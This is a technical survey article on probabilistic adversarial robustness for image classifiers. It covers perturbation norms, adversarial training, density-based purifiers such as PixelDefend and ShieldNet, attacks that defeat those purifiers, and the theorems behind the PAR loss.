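# Probabilistic adversarial robustness: moving inputs to regions free of adversarial examples

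## What robustness means and where probability enters

Probabilistic adversarial robustness (PAR) is a framework for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels them. Theagarajan, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *ShieldNets*, a paper presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2019. Their defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model that randomly transforms each image before it reaches the classifier. Training aims to concentrate most of the transformation's probability on images that the classifier labels correctly. A set of such images is an adversary-free region ("adversarial-free zone" in the paper).

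Most defences of the time required a new architecture or retraining, and an operator whose classifier is already in service often cannot do either. PAR is designed for such operators and adds protection outside the classifier without changing it. Theagarajan and colleagues built one such system, ShieldNet, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of animals and vehicles).

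Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attacks of this type to 1988 and lists work from 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker could compute such inputs for neural networks by following a gradient. This takes little computation, but random disturbances rarely produce an adversarial example unless they are large, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees. Much of the confusion over the word "probabilistic" in this field comes from this difference between random disturbances and those an attacker chooses.

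### Classifiers and the perturbation ball

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing each number by 255 turns the image into a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$, with $d = 3072$. A classifier $f$ maps each point to one of $k$ labels; for CIFAR-10, $k = 10$. The classifier uses a neural network with parameters $\theta$ to compute one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and $f(x)$ is the label with the highest probability.

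The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over the training images is low. Attackers exploit the fact that this average leaves out images a small step away from the training images.

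An attacker with no limits could simply replace the frog with a truck, so the definition of an attack needs a bound. The usual one is a perturbation ball, the set of all changes $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Its standard limit for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets each of an image's 3,072 numbers rise or fall by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, displayed attacked images at this setting and judged the changes barely perceptible. Each number can take 17 values (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255), so the ball of images within this limit contains roughly $10^{3780}$ images, too many to check individually.

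The ℓ2 norm limits the overall length of a perturbation, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows that a length of 1.0 allows a full 255-step change to one pixel, 25 steps at each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps at each of 1,000. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Neither the ℓ2 ball nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other. A perturbation that changes every number by the 8 steps allowed under the ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 confined to a single number changes it by 127 steps, far beyond the ℓ∞ limit. Readers therefore need to know the norm and the radius to interpret a robustness figure.

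Both limits come from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. They follow earlier work in choosing radii small enough that the true label should stay the same across the ball. They acknowledge that robustness inside the ball is necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation or colour shift can move an input well outside it.

### The worst case, and what attacks can measure

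A classifier has worst-case robustness at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

One bad perturbation among the $10^{3780}$ is enough to violate robustness. Brau and colleagues use a slightly different property, ε-robustness, which requires only that the prediction stay the same across the ball. A classifier can satisfy ε-robustness while confidently giving the same wrong answer throughout the ball, so they count an image as a success only when the prediction is both stable and correct.

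Checking the condition exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that for ℓp balls the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Researchers instead attack the classifier and report its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under a given attack. This figure can overestimate the true robustness, because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. Researchers can also look for a certificate, which is a proof, sometimes holding only with a stated confidence, that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. Counting certified images usually underestimates robustness, because some robust images can't be certified. If 60% of test images survive an attack and 45% are certified with the correct label, the true figure lies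 between 45% and 60%.

Most attacks on images use the gradient of the loss to increase it. The simplest takes a single step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, which changes each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever one leaves the ball, moves the image back to the nearest point inside. Both methods need the gradient, and whether an attacker can compute it depends on what they know about the system. In NIST's classification, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. Black-box attackers often compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the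 target.

NIST's white-box category also covers defence-aware attacks, whose designers know every detail of the defence. This matters for PAR, which places a second model in front of the classifier. An attacker may know every weight of the classifier but nothing about the second model, and a test against that attacker is white-box only in a weak sense.

RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, a sequence of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Each attack after the first runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. RobustBench's 2020 rules exclude classifiers with a random component. Croce and colleagues argue that randomness often makes the gradient noisy, which defeats standard attacks without adding much real robustness. PAR's transformation is random, so those rules exclude a PAR defence, and testing it requires attacks tailored to it.

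### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence takes the opposite route to PAR and changes the classifier. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples paired with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

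In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch, then updates $\theta$ on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data.

If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a loss near zero would guarantee robustness. PGD finds only some high-loss point, so the procedure minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues explain, and provides no certificate. Mądry and colleagues had reason to think this bound was close to the true worst case. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based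 attack would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such a search would miss.

Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against its strongest white-box attacker and more than 64% against black-box ones, which gives some idea of how much knowing the model helps an attacker. Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, so it still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. On average, the listed models are 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial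 training thus reduces clean accuracy, and it requires a training run, so it can't help someone who is unable to retrain the model.

### Generative models and the density of images

A defence that redraws images needs to represent what real images look like, which a generative model does by modelling the distribution of the data. Such a model can draw new samples and, in some cases, compute how probable a given input is. A generative model placed before a classifier to remove perturbations is called a purifier.

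Every possible 32 × 32 colour image can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of these points look like television static, and photographs of things like frogs and trucks occupy a tiny part of the space. A probability density assigns each point a value that is large where real photographs are concentrated and close to zero in the static, scaled so that the total over the whole space is one. The probability of an image falling in a region is the density added up across that region, so the density at a single point is not the probability of that exact image. Researchers mostly use density to compare images. Under a given model, one image may have a thousand times the density of another.

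PixelCNN, the generative model in both PixelDefend and ShieldNet, computes this quantity by going through the image in reading order:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

At each position, the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 values the next number could take, given all the numbers before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the image's 3,072 actual values gives the probability of the whole image, $p(x)$. The literature tends to call this a "density", though it is strictly a probability because the values are whole numbers. Drawing each number in turn from the network's probabilities generates a new image. Because the products are very small, Song and colleagues convert them to bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by 3,072. A model that gave all 256 values equal probability would score exactly 8, and lower scores mean more probable images.

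The density is learned from the training images alone, without the classifier. The classifier can still mislabel an image that is very probable under PixelCNN, so a purifier that aims for probable images has a different target from one that aims for correctly labelled images.

### Three quantities that share the word "probabilistic"

Between November 2018 and June 2019, three papers brought probability into robustness, each by making a different thing random. The table gives each approach in the same notation, where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the input it receives and $y$ is the correct label.

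| Approach | What is random | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | The transformed input $x'$ | $\Pr_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}[f(x') = y]$ | How often does the transformation turn $x$ into an image that the classifier labels correctly? |
| Probabilistic robustness (PR) | The perturbation $\delta$ | $\Pr_{\delta \sim p}[f(x+\delta) = y]$ | What share of perturbations does the classifier withstand? |
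| Randomized smoothing | The noise $\eta$ added before a vote | $g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}[f(x+\eta) = c]$ | Which label wins among noisy copies of $x$, and how far can an attacker move $x$ before another could win? |

The formulas are similar, but their randomness comes from different sources. Under PAR, the attacker picks the input, possibly the worst one in the ball, and the defender's model $q$ then draws $x'$. PR involves no attacker, and the perturbation is drawn from a stated distribution $p$, such as a uniform distribution over the ball. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measured the complement, the probability that such a draw causes an error. In randomized smoothing, the attacker again picks the input first. The defender then adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it and takes the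 majority label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change within an ℓ2 ball whose radius grows with the label's lead in the vote.

These measures of robustness can give very different results for the same image. Suppose that one perturbation in a million fools a classifier on a certain picture of a frog. PR under uniform draws is then 0.999999, but worst-case robustness fails, and a white-box attacker may well find such a perturbation in a few dozen gradient steps. PAR measures how often the transformation corrects the attacked image. If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 transformed draws "frog", the PAR probability at that input is about 0.95. A smoothed classifier instead labels many noisy copies of the attacked image and returns the most common label. If 800 of 1,000 copies are labeled "frog", it returns "frog", and the size of the lead also gives a radius within which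 further perturbation cannot change the result.

The names add to the confusion. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposed the term "probabilistic robustness" for a network that is robust with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the inputs it meets in use, where $\varepsilon$ is a failure rate, not the radius of a ball. Later authors mostly use the term for Webb and colleagues' measure, which fixes the input and varies the perturbation. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, defines it that way, and PR has the same meaning in the table. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) differs by only one word from "probabilistic adversarial robustness", but its subject is PR. Its method uses no purifier and trains the classifier's own weights, a step that Theagarajan and colleagues set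 out to avoid.

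## The idea that adversarial images are improbable images

PAR builds on a 2017 hypothesis by Song and colleagues that adversarial examples "mainly lie in the low probability regions" of the distribution behind the training images. A classifier has seen few training images from those regions, so its labels there are unreliable, much as a network trained on handwritten digits does badly on photographs of house numbers. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and test inputs covariate shift. The hypothesis would also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same images would be unreliable in the same regions. If the hypothesis is right, a purifier can restore the correct label by moving the image a short way to a region of higher probability.

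### How a small change lowers an image's probability

To measure density, Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on clean images. Taking logarithms turns PixelCNN's product of probabilities into a sum of costs in bits:

$$-\log_2 p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

In a patch of clear sky, given the numbers above and to the left, the network might assign probability 1/4 to the value that continues the patch smoothly and 1/1,024 to a value eight steps away. The smooth value then takes 2 bits to encode and the shifted one takes 10. One such shift hardly matters, but an attack can shift nearly every number in the image while people barely notice the change, and the extra bits add up. Clean CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0 bits per dimension. An attacked image at 4.5 takes an extra 1.5 bits for each of its 3,072 numbers, which makes it $2^{4608}$ times less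 probable under the model.

Song and colleagues perturbed test images in five ways, all within 8/255: random noise, a single gradient-sign step (FGSM), a many-step version close to PGD (BIM), and two attacks that look for very small perturbations (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner). The target was a ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 92% accuracy on clean images. All five systematically lowered the images' probability under PixelCNN, which was trained without any information about the attacks.

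### The rank test

A raw probability does not tell an operator whether an image is suspicious, because some ordinary photographs are also improbable. Song and colleagues therefore compared each input with the training images. Let $T$ be the number of training images, out of $N$, that are no more probable than the input. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

Suppose there are 99 training images and an adversarial image of a frog is more probable than only two of them. Then $T = 2$ and $p = 3/100 = 0.03$. A clean image of a truck that is more probable than 60 of them gets $p = 0.61$. Rejecting every image with a p-value below 0.05 therefore rejects the frog and accepts the truck. It also rejects about 5% of clean images, because the p-values of new images from the training distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

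The p-values of clean CIFAR-10 test images were spread almost evenly, while those of attacked images were mostly near zero. The effect was weaker for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, whose perturbations are smaller. Theagarajan and colleagues later used the same p-values to evaluate ShieldNet. The test detects only low density, so an input more probable than every training image gets $p = 1$, the best possible score, even if it looks odd.

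### PixelDefend

PixelDefend is the purifier that Song and colleagues built on this finding. Given an input $x$, it looks for the most probable image nearby:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

The purifier's radius should exceed the attacker's, so that the clean original is among the candidates. Song and colleagues used a radius of 16 steps for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion-MNIST. The search may still return a different image if another candidate is more probable than the original. If the radius is too large, purification can also change what the picture shows.

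Solving this problem exactly is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimiser lowered the probability from most starting points. PixelDefend instead goes through the image in reading order and chooses a value for one number at a time. If a number is 120 and the radius is 16, it may choose any value from 104 to 136. PixelCNN computes the probability of each value given the numbers already purified, and PixelDefend picks the most probable one in the range, say 111. The procedure is greedy, because it never revisits a choice, even if that choice leads to less probable values later. The purified images were much more probable than the attacked images but still less probable than clean ones. PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card.

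Purifying clean images can reduce accuracy. With a very large radius, purification would turn every input into the single most probable image, and the classifier would get most of them wrong. An adaptive version therefore leaves an image unchanged if it is already probable enough, which for CIFAR-10 meant below 3.2 bits per dimension. Song and colleagues chose this threshold based on the attacks they expected, so, as they acknowledged, the adaptive version is not fully independent of the attack.

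The table gives their accuracies in percent for a ResNet. "Strongest attack" means the lowest accuracy under any of the five perturbation methods.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, strongest attack (8/255) | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, strongest attack (25/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 91 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87 | 32 | 91 | 63 |
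| PixelDefend, ordinary classifier | 85 | 46 | 88 | 74 |
| Adaptive PixelDefend and FGSM training | 90 | 70 | 91 | 84 |

The paper's headline gains, from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST, compare the third row with the last, so they combine the effect of the purifier with that of a differently trained classifier. Without retraining the classifier, the purifier reached 46% and 74%, as the fourth row shows. These figures are now of historical interest, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, cut PixelDefend's 46% to 9% with a defence-aware attack.

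### Low density without errors

The PixelDefend paper's own results on random noise are a problem for the hypothesis. Noise of up to 8 steps raised 9,874 of 10,000 test images above 4.5 bits per dimension, a level that only 175 of the clean images exceeded. The ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. BIM reduced the ResNet's accuracy to zero under the same limit.

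Song and colleagues replied that neural networks tolerate noise because of how they are built, and that the data do not guarantee this tolerance. They described a modified classifier that copies the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above it. By their calculation, it would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. So two classifiers can be almost equally good on clean images and behave completely differently in sparse regions. This is a fair point, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one, namely that low density allows a classifier to make mistakes without causing any particular mistake. Noise and BIM both move images into sparse regions, so the large difference in damage must come from the direction of the change, which BIM chooses using the classifier's gradient.

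### Adversarial examples in dense regions

A purifier depends more on the claim that an image in a dense region gets the right label. Song and colleagues had noticed a warning sign for this claim, since PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it. They still expected adversarial examples that fool both the classifier and PixelCNN to be rare. They argued that because the two models are trained separately, the directions that mislead the classifier should have little to do with the directions that raise probability under PixelCNN.

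Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested this directly. They first confirmed the original finding. With a cut-off of 4.68 bits per dimension, a PixelCNN detector flagged 99.7% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and only 1% of clean ones. They then gave the attacker access to PixelCNN and ran PGD on a combined objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; J(x') - \lambda \log p(x').$$

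Here $J$ is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. The second term favours probable images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attack, still within 8/255, produced images that fooled the classifier and were more probable than the clean originals. The detector caught none of them at the same cut-off. Moving such an image to a denser region need not bring it closer to the original. The adaptive PixelDefend would leave the image unchanged if it scored below 3.2 bits per dimension.

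A similar weakness affects purifiers that use no explicit density. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator $G$ learns to turn short random vectors $z$ into realistic images. It searches for the generated image closest to the input $x$, using gradient descent from several random starting points to minimise $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$ over $z$, and passes that image to the classifier in place of $x$. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie close to the generator's output set and adversarial ones further away, so that the replacement would remove the perturbation.

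Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples inside the output set. They started from the $z$ whose image was closest to a given handwritten digit, then adjusted $z$ to minimise the distance to the digit plus a term that rewarded misclassification. The search succeeded for every digit they tried and took less than a minute per digit. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the average ℓ2 distortion was only 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, because each is its own closest match in the output set.

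Defense-GAN as implemented resisted this attack only because its search is imperfect and moves such images to other points. A second attack, which accounted for the imperfect search, reduced its accuracy to 55%. The principle behind the defence is therefore weaker than the implementation, and a better optimiser could have made Defense-GAN easier to fool.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), which shares its lead author with PixelDefend, searched for generated images that a classifier mislabelled and asked five people to label each one. For one certified MNIST classifier, most of the five raters saw the intended digit in 88.8% of the images that fooled it. The generator made these images from scratch, so they fall outside the usual perturbation ball and do not break the certificate. But they show that a classifier can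 mislabel an image that is typical of its class both under a generative model and to people.

All these results depend on learned models of the data, which might be inaccurate. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using an artificial task whose true density is known. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. The density is uniform over both spheres. The trained network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a version of PGD confined to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Density cannot distinguish the errors from correctly classified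 points, since it is the same at every point. The result may not carry over to photographs, but it refutes the general claim that adversarial examples must lie in low-density regions.

Other work partly supports the hypothesis. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the data manifold, the thin set of realistic images within the space of all possible ones, but it also computed adversarial examples that stay on it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used images from a known generating process and had only limited success when it restricted the attack to images that process could generate. Some of the errors it did find also looked ambiguous to people. These results are consistent with the others if the hypothesis is about what standard attacks usually produce. Standard attacks are not designed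 to keep the image probable, and most directions away from a photograph lead to less probable images. An attacker who wants a probable adversarial example has to search for one, and several of these searches succeeded.

Whether adversarial images are improbable also depends on the classifier. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) found that adversarial examples lie in low-density regions when the classifier has ordinary training. With adversarially trained classifiers, the adversarial and clean images had almost the same distribution of energy, a quantity that falls as density rises, so a density test would have little to detect.

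### What the densest images look like

PixelDefend's objective also has a problem unrelated to attackers. In high dimensions, the most probable single outcome can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads. But you will almost certainly get about 600 heads, because far more sequences have about that many. A typical photograph has many small, unpredictable details, much as a typical sequence has about 400 tails.

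Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of generative model, including PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and measured the probability of photographs of house numbers. The models assigned the house numbers higher probability than the animals and vehicles in the training data. For Glow, a model that computes exact densities, the averages were 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images (fewer bits mean higher probability). Models trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. Song and colleagues had used house numbers as their example of data far from a training set, but with these models a rank test for low density would have let most of them pass.

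Diffusion models, newer generative models that create images by removing noise in many small steps, show the same effect. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered these models towards high density and got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. High density under these models largely reflects a lack of detail. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 face images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how far the image file could be compressed.

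Purifiers now use diffusion models, but the explanation of why they work has changed little. *NAPPure* (2025) still describes typical purification as moving an image to higher probability density, back to the manifold of real images. Karczewski and colleagues' results suggest that a purifier should not increase the density too much. Increasing it may remove a perturbation at first, but going further also removes the texture and edges that a classifier needs.

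## The PAR objective and its theorems

PAR scores a purified image by the classifier's loss, whereas PixelDefend looks for probable images. Under PAR, an image counts as good if the classifier confidently gives it the correct label. Theagarajan and colleagues wrote this aim as a loss function and proved two theorems about its minimum. *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks* (Theagarajan and Bhanu, 2021) restated the loss and the second theorem for purifiers of any kind.

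### From a random map to a loss

Let $x$ be a clean image with correct label $y$, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's perturbation, chosen from the ball $\Delta$. The defence receives only the sum $x+\delta$. The purifier maps this input to a probability distribution over images, $\pi_\omega(x' \mid x+\delta)$, and draws one image $x'$ from it. Training adjusts the purifier's parameters $\omega$ and keeps the classifier's parameters $\theta$ fixed.

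An ordinary function also fits this description. As *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) explains, a deterministic map is a random one that puts all its probability on a single output. Such a distribution is called a Dirac measure. Although the P in PAR stands for "probabilistic", the best maps in both of its theorems are deterministic.

An attacker who knows both models can choose $\delta$ but not the purifier's random draw, so the best attack maximises the expected loss:

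$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \int \pi_\omega(x' \mid x+\delta)\, L(\theta, x', y)\, dx'.$$

Suppose that for one perturbation the purifier produces an image with loss 0.1 in 95% of draws and one with loss 4.6 in the other 5%. The integral is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.325. The attacker searches the ball for the perturbation that maximizes this integral.

The PAR loss contains the same integral, but it averages over perturbations where the attacker maximises:

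$$L_{\text{PAR}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \int_\Delta p(\delta)\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi_\omega(\cdot \mid x+\delta)}\big[L(\theta, x', y)\big]\, d\delta.$$

The distribution $p(\delta)$ specifies the perturbations used to train the purifier. To estimate the loss, the trainer picks a training image, draws a perturbation from $p$, draws a purified image from $\pi_\omega$ and computes the classifier's loss on it. Training adjusts $\omega$ to lower the average loss. The direct way is to pass gradients back through the classifier, which requires access to its weights even though training doesn't change them. For operators without that access, Theagarajan and Bhanu trained a substitute classifier to imitate the original.

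Training a purifier on a fixed classifier's loss predates PAR. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) trained several image denoisers, one of them on this loss. Its training set, a concrete example of $p(\delta)$, held seven attacked versions of each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs. These were made with one-step and multi-step gradient attacks, with perturbation limits between 1 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

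In practice, the trainer replaces the expectations with an average over $N$ samples and adds a regularisation term $R$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x'_i, y_i) + \lambda R(\omega).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Without such a term, the classifier's loss would not require the output to resemble the input. A purifier could then score very well by acting as a second classifier. For example, it could classify an image as a frog and output the same stock picture of a frog every time.

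*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a later example of a term of this kind. It fine-tunes a pre-trained generative model on its original generative loss plus the frozen classifier's loss. For one of the paper's purifiers, the generative part rewards images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and penalises the sum of absolute pixel differences between input and output.

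### Two theorems and a corollary

**Theorem 1.** If the purifier returns the clean image $x$ with probability 1 for every $\delta$ in the ball, then $L_{\text{PAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[L(\theta, x, y)]$, the classifier's ordinary training loss.

The proof is by substitution. Every draw is $x' = x$, so the inner expectation equals $L(\theta, x, y)$. This value does not depend on $\delta$, and $p$ sums to one over the ball, so averaging over $\delta$ leaves it unchanged. A classifier with 92% accuracy on clean images would keep that accuracy under any attack within the limit.

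**Theorem 2.** Suppose that $L$ is continuous on the ball around $x$ and that the purifier only outputs images inside that ball. Let

$$\beta_0 = \arg\min_{\beta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\beta, y).$$

Then $L_{\text{PAR}} \ge \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[L(\theta, x+\beta_0, y)]$, with equality if the purifier always outputs $x+\beta_0$.

The ball is closed and bounded, so a continuous loss reaches its minimum in it, and $\beta_0$ exists. Every possible output $x'$ lies in the ball, so its loss is at least $L(\theta, x+\beta_0, y)$. The inner expectation is an average of these losses, so it can't be lower than this minimum either. The minimum is the same for every $\delta$, so averaging over $p$ preserves the inequality, and so does averaging over images. If the purifier always outputs $x+\beta_0$, each inequality becomes an equality.

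Cross-entropy is never negative, so a lower bound must exist. The theorem adds the bound's value and a map that reaches it.

A corollary follows. Zero is one of the perturbations in the ball, so the clean image is one of the candidates for $x+\beta_0$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\beta_0, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

With the best possible purifier, the classifier's loss under attack would therefore be no higher than its loss on clean images without a purifier, and usually lower. Neither theorem shows that training finds such a purifier, and Theagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach the bound.

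### Restoring an image or making it easier to label

The ideal map in Theorem 1 undoes the attack, while the one in Theorem 2 adds a perturbation chosen to help the classifier. Liao and colleagues had already compared similar aims by training the same denoising network with different losses. One version minimised the pixel difference from the clean image, another the difference in the classifier's scores just before the softmax, and a third the classification loss, as PAR does. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, at two attack limits.

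| Training loss of the denoiser | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Pixel difference | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Difference in scores | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Classification loss | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 |

At the larger limit, the pixel-trained denoiser cut the average distance from the clean image by more than 60%, but accuracy did not improve. The small remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it was almost as disruptive as the original attack. Theorem 1 therefore provides little assurance about a purifier whose output is only close to the clean image. The score-trained denoiser's outputs were further from the clean images than the attacked images were, yet the classifier labelled most of these outputs correctly. Liao and colleagues concluded that this denoiser partly removes the attack and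 partly adds a favourable perturbation. The attacks in this test targeted the classifier alone, so the accuracies are little guide to how the defence would perform against an attacker who also knows the denoiser.

Later work has mostly given up on exact restoration. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) defines success as the classifier giving the purified image the same label as the clean image, even if the two images differ. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it. Theorem 2 is therefore more relevant than the other theorem to purifiers used in practice.

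### The optimal map needs information it doesn't have

The criticisms from here on are the present author's own, except where a source is named.

The point $x+\beta_0$ depends on the clean image and its correct label, but the purifier receives only $x+\delta$. The proof of Theorem 2 picks the best output separately for each pair $(x, y)$. A real purifier can't do this when two pairs lead to the same input. If a frog image and a cat image become the same image $z$ after perturbation, the purifier has one distribution $\pi_\omega(\cdot \mid z)$ for both.

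The assumption that outputs stay in the ball around $x$ has the same problem. Given $z$, the clean image could be anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of it. The only output certain to be within $\varepsilon$ of every candidate is $z$ itself, because the balls around candidates on opposite sides of $z$ meet only at $z$. A purifier that changes its input can therefore satisfy the assumption only if it rules out some candidates, for example because they don't look like photographs. PixelDefend can move its input by up to 16 steps, so after an attack of 8 steps its output can be as far as 24 steps from the clean image.

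A bound that respects what the purifier receives is easy to derive. Let $P(y \mid z)$ be the probability that the correct label is $y$ given the input $z = x+\delta$, when images come from the data and perturbations from $p$. Grouping the terms of the PAR loss by input gives

$$L_{\text{PAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi_\omega(\cdot \mid z)} \Big[\sum_y P(y \mid z)\, L(\theta, x', y)\Big] \;\ge\; H(y \mid x+\delta).$$

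The right-hand side is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. It is zero if every input determines its label, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if every input leaves two labels equally likely. The inequality holds because the true probabilities $P(y \mid z)$ minimize the expected cross-entropy. Training therefore cannot reduce a purifier's expected loss below this value, whatever the bound in Theorem 2.

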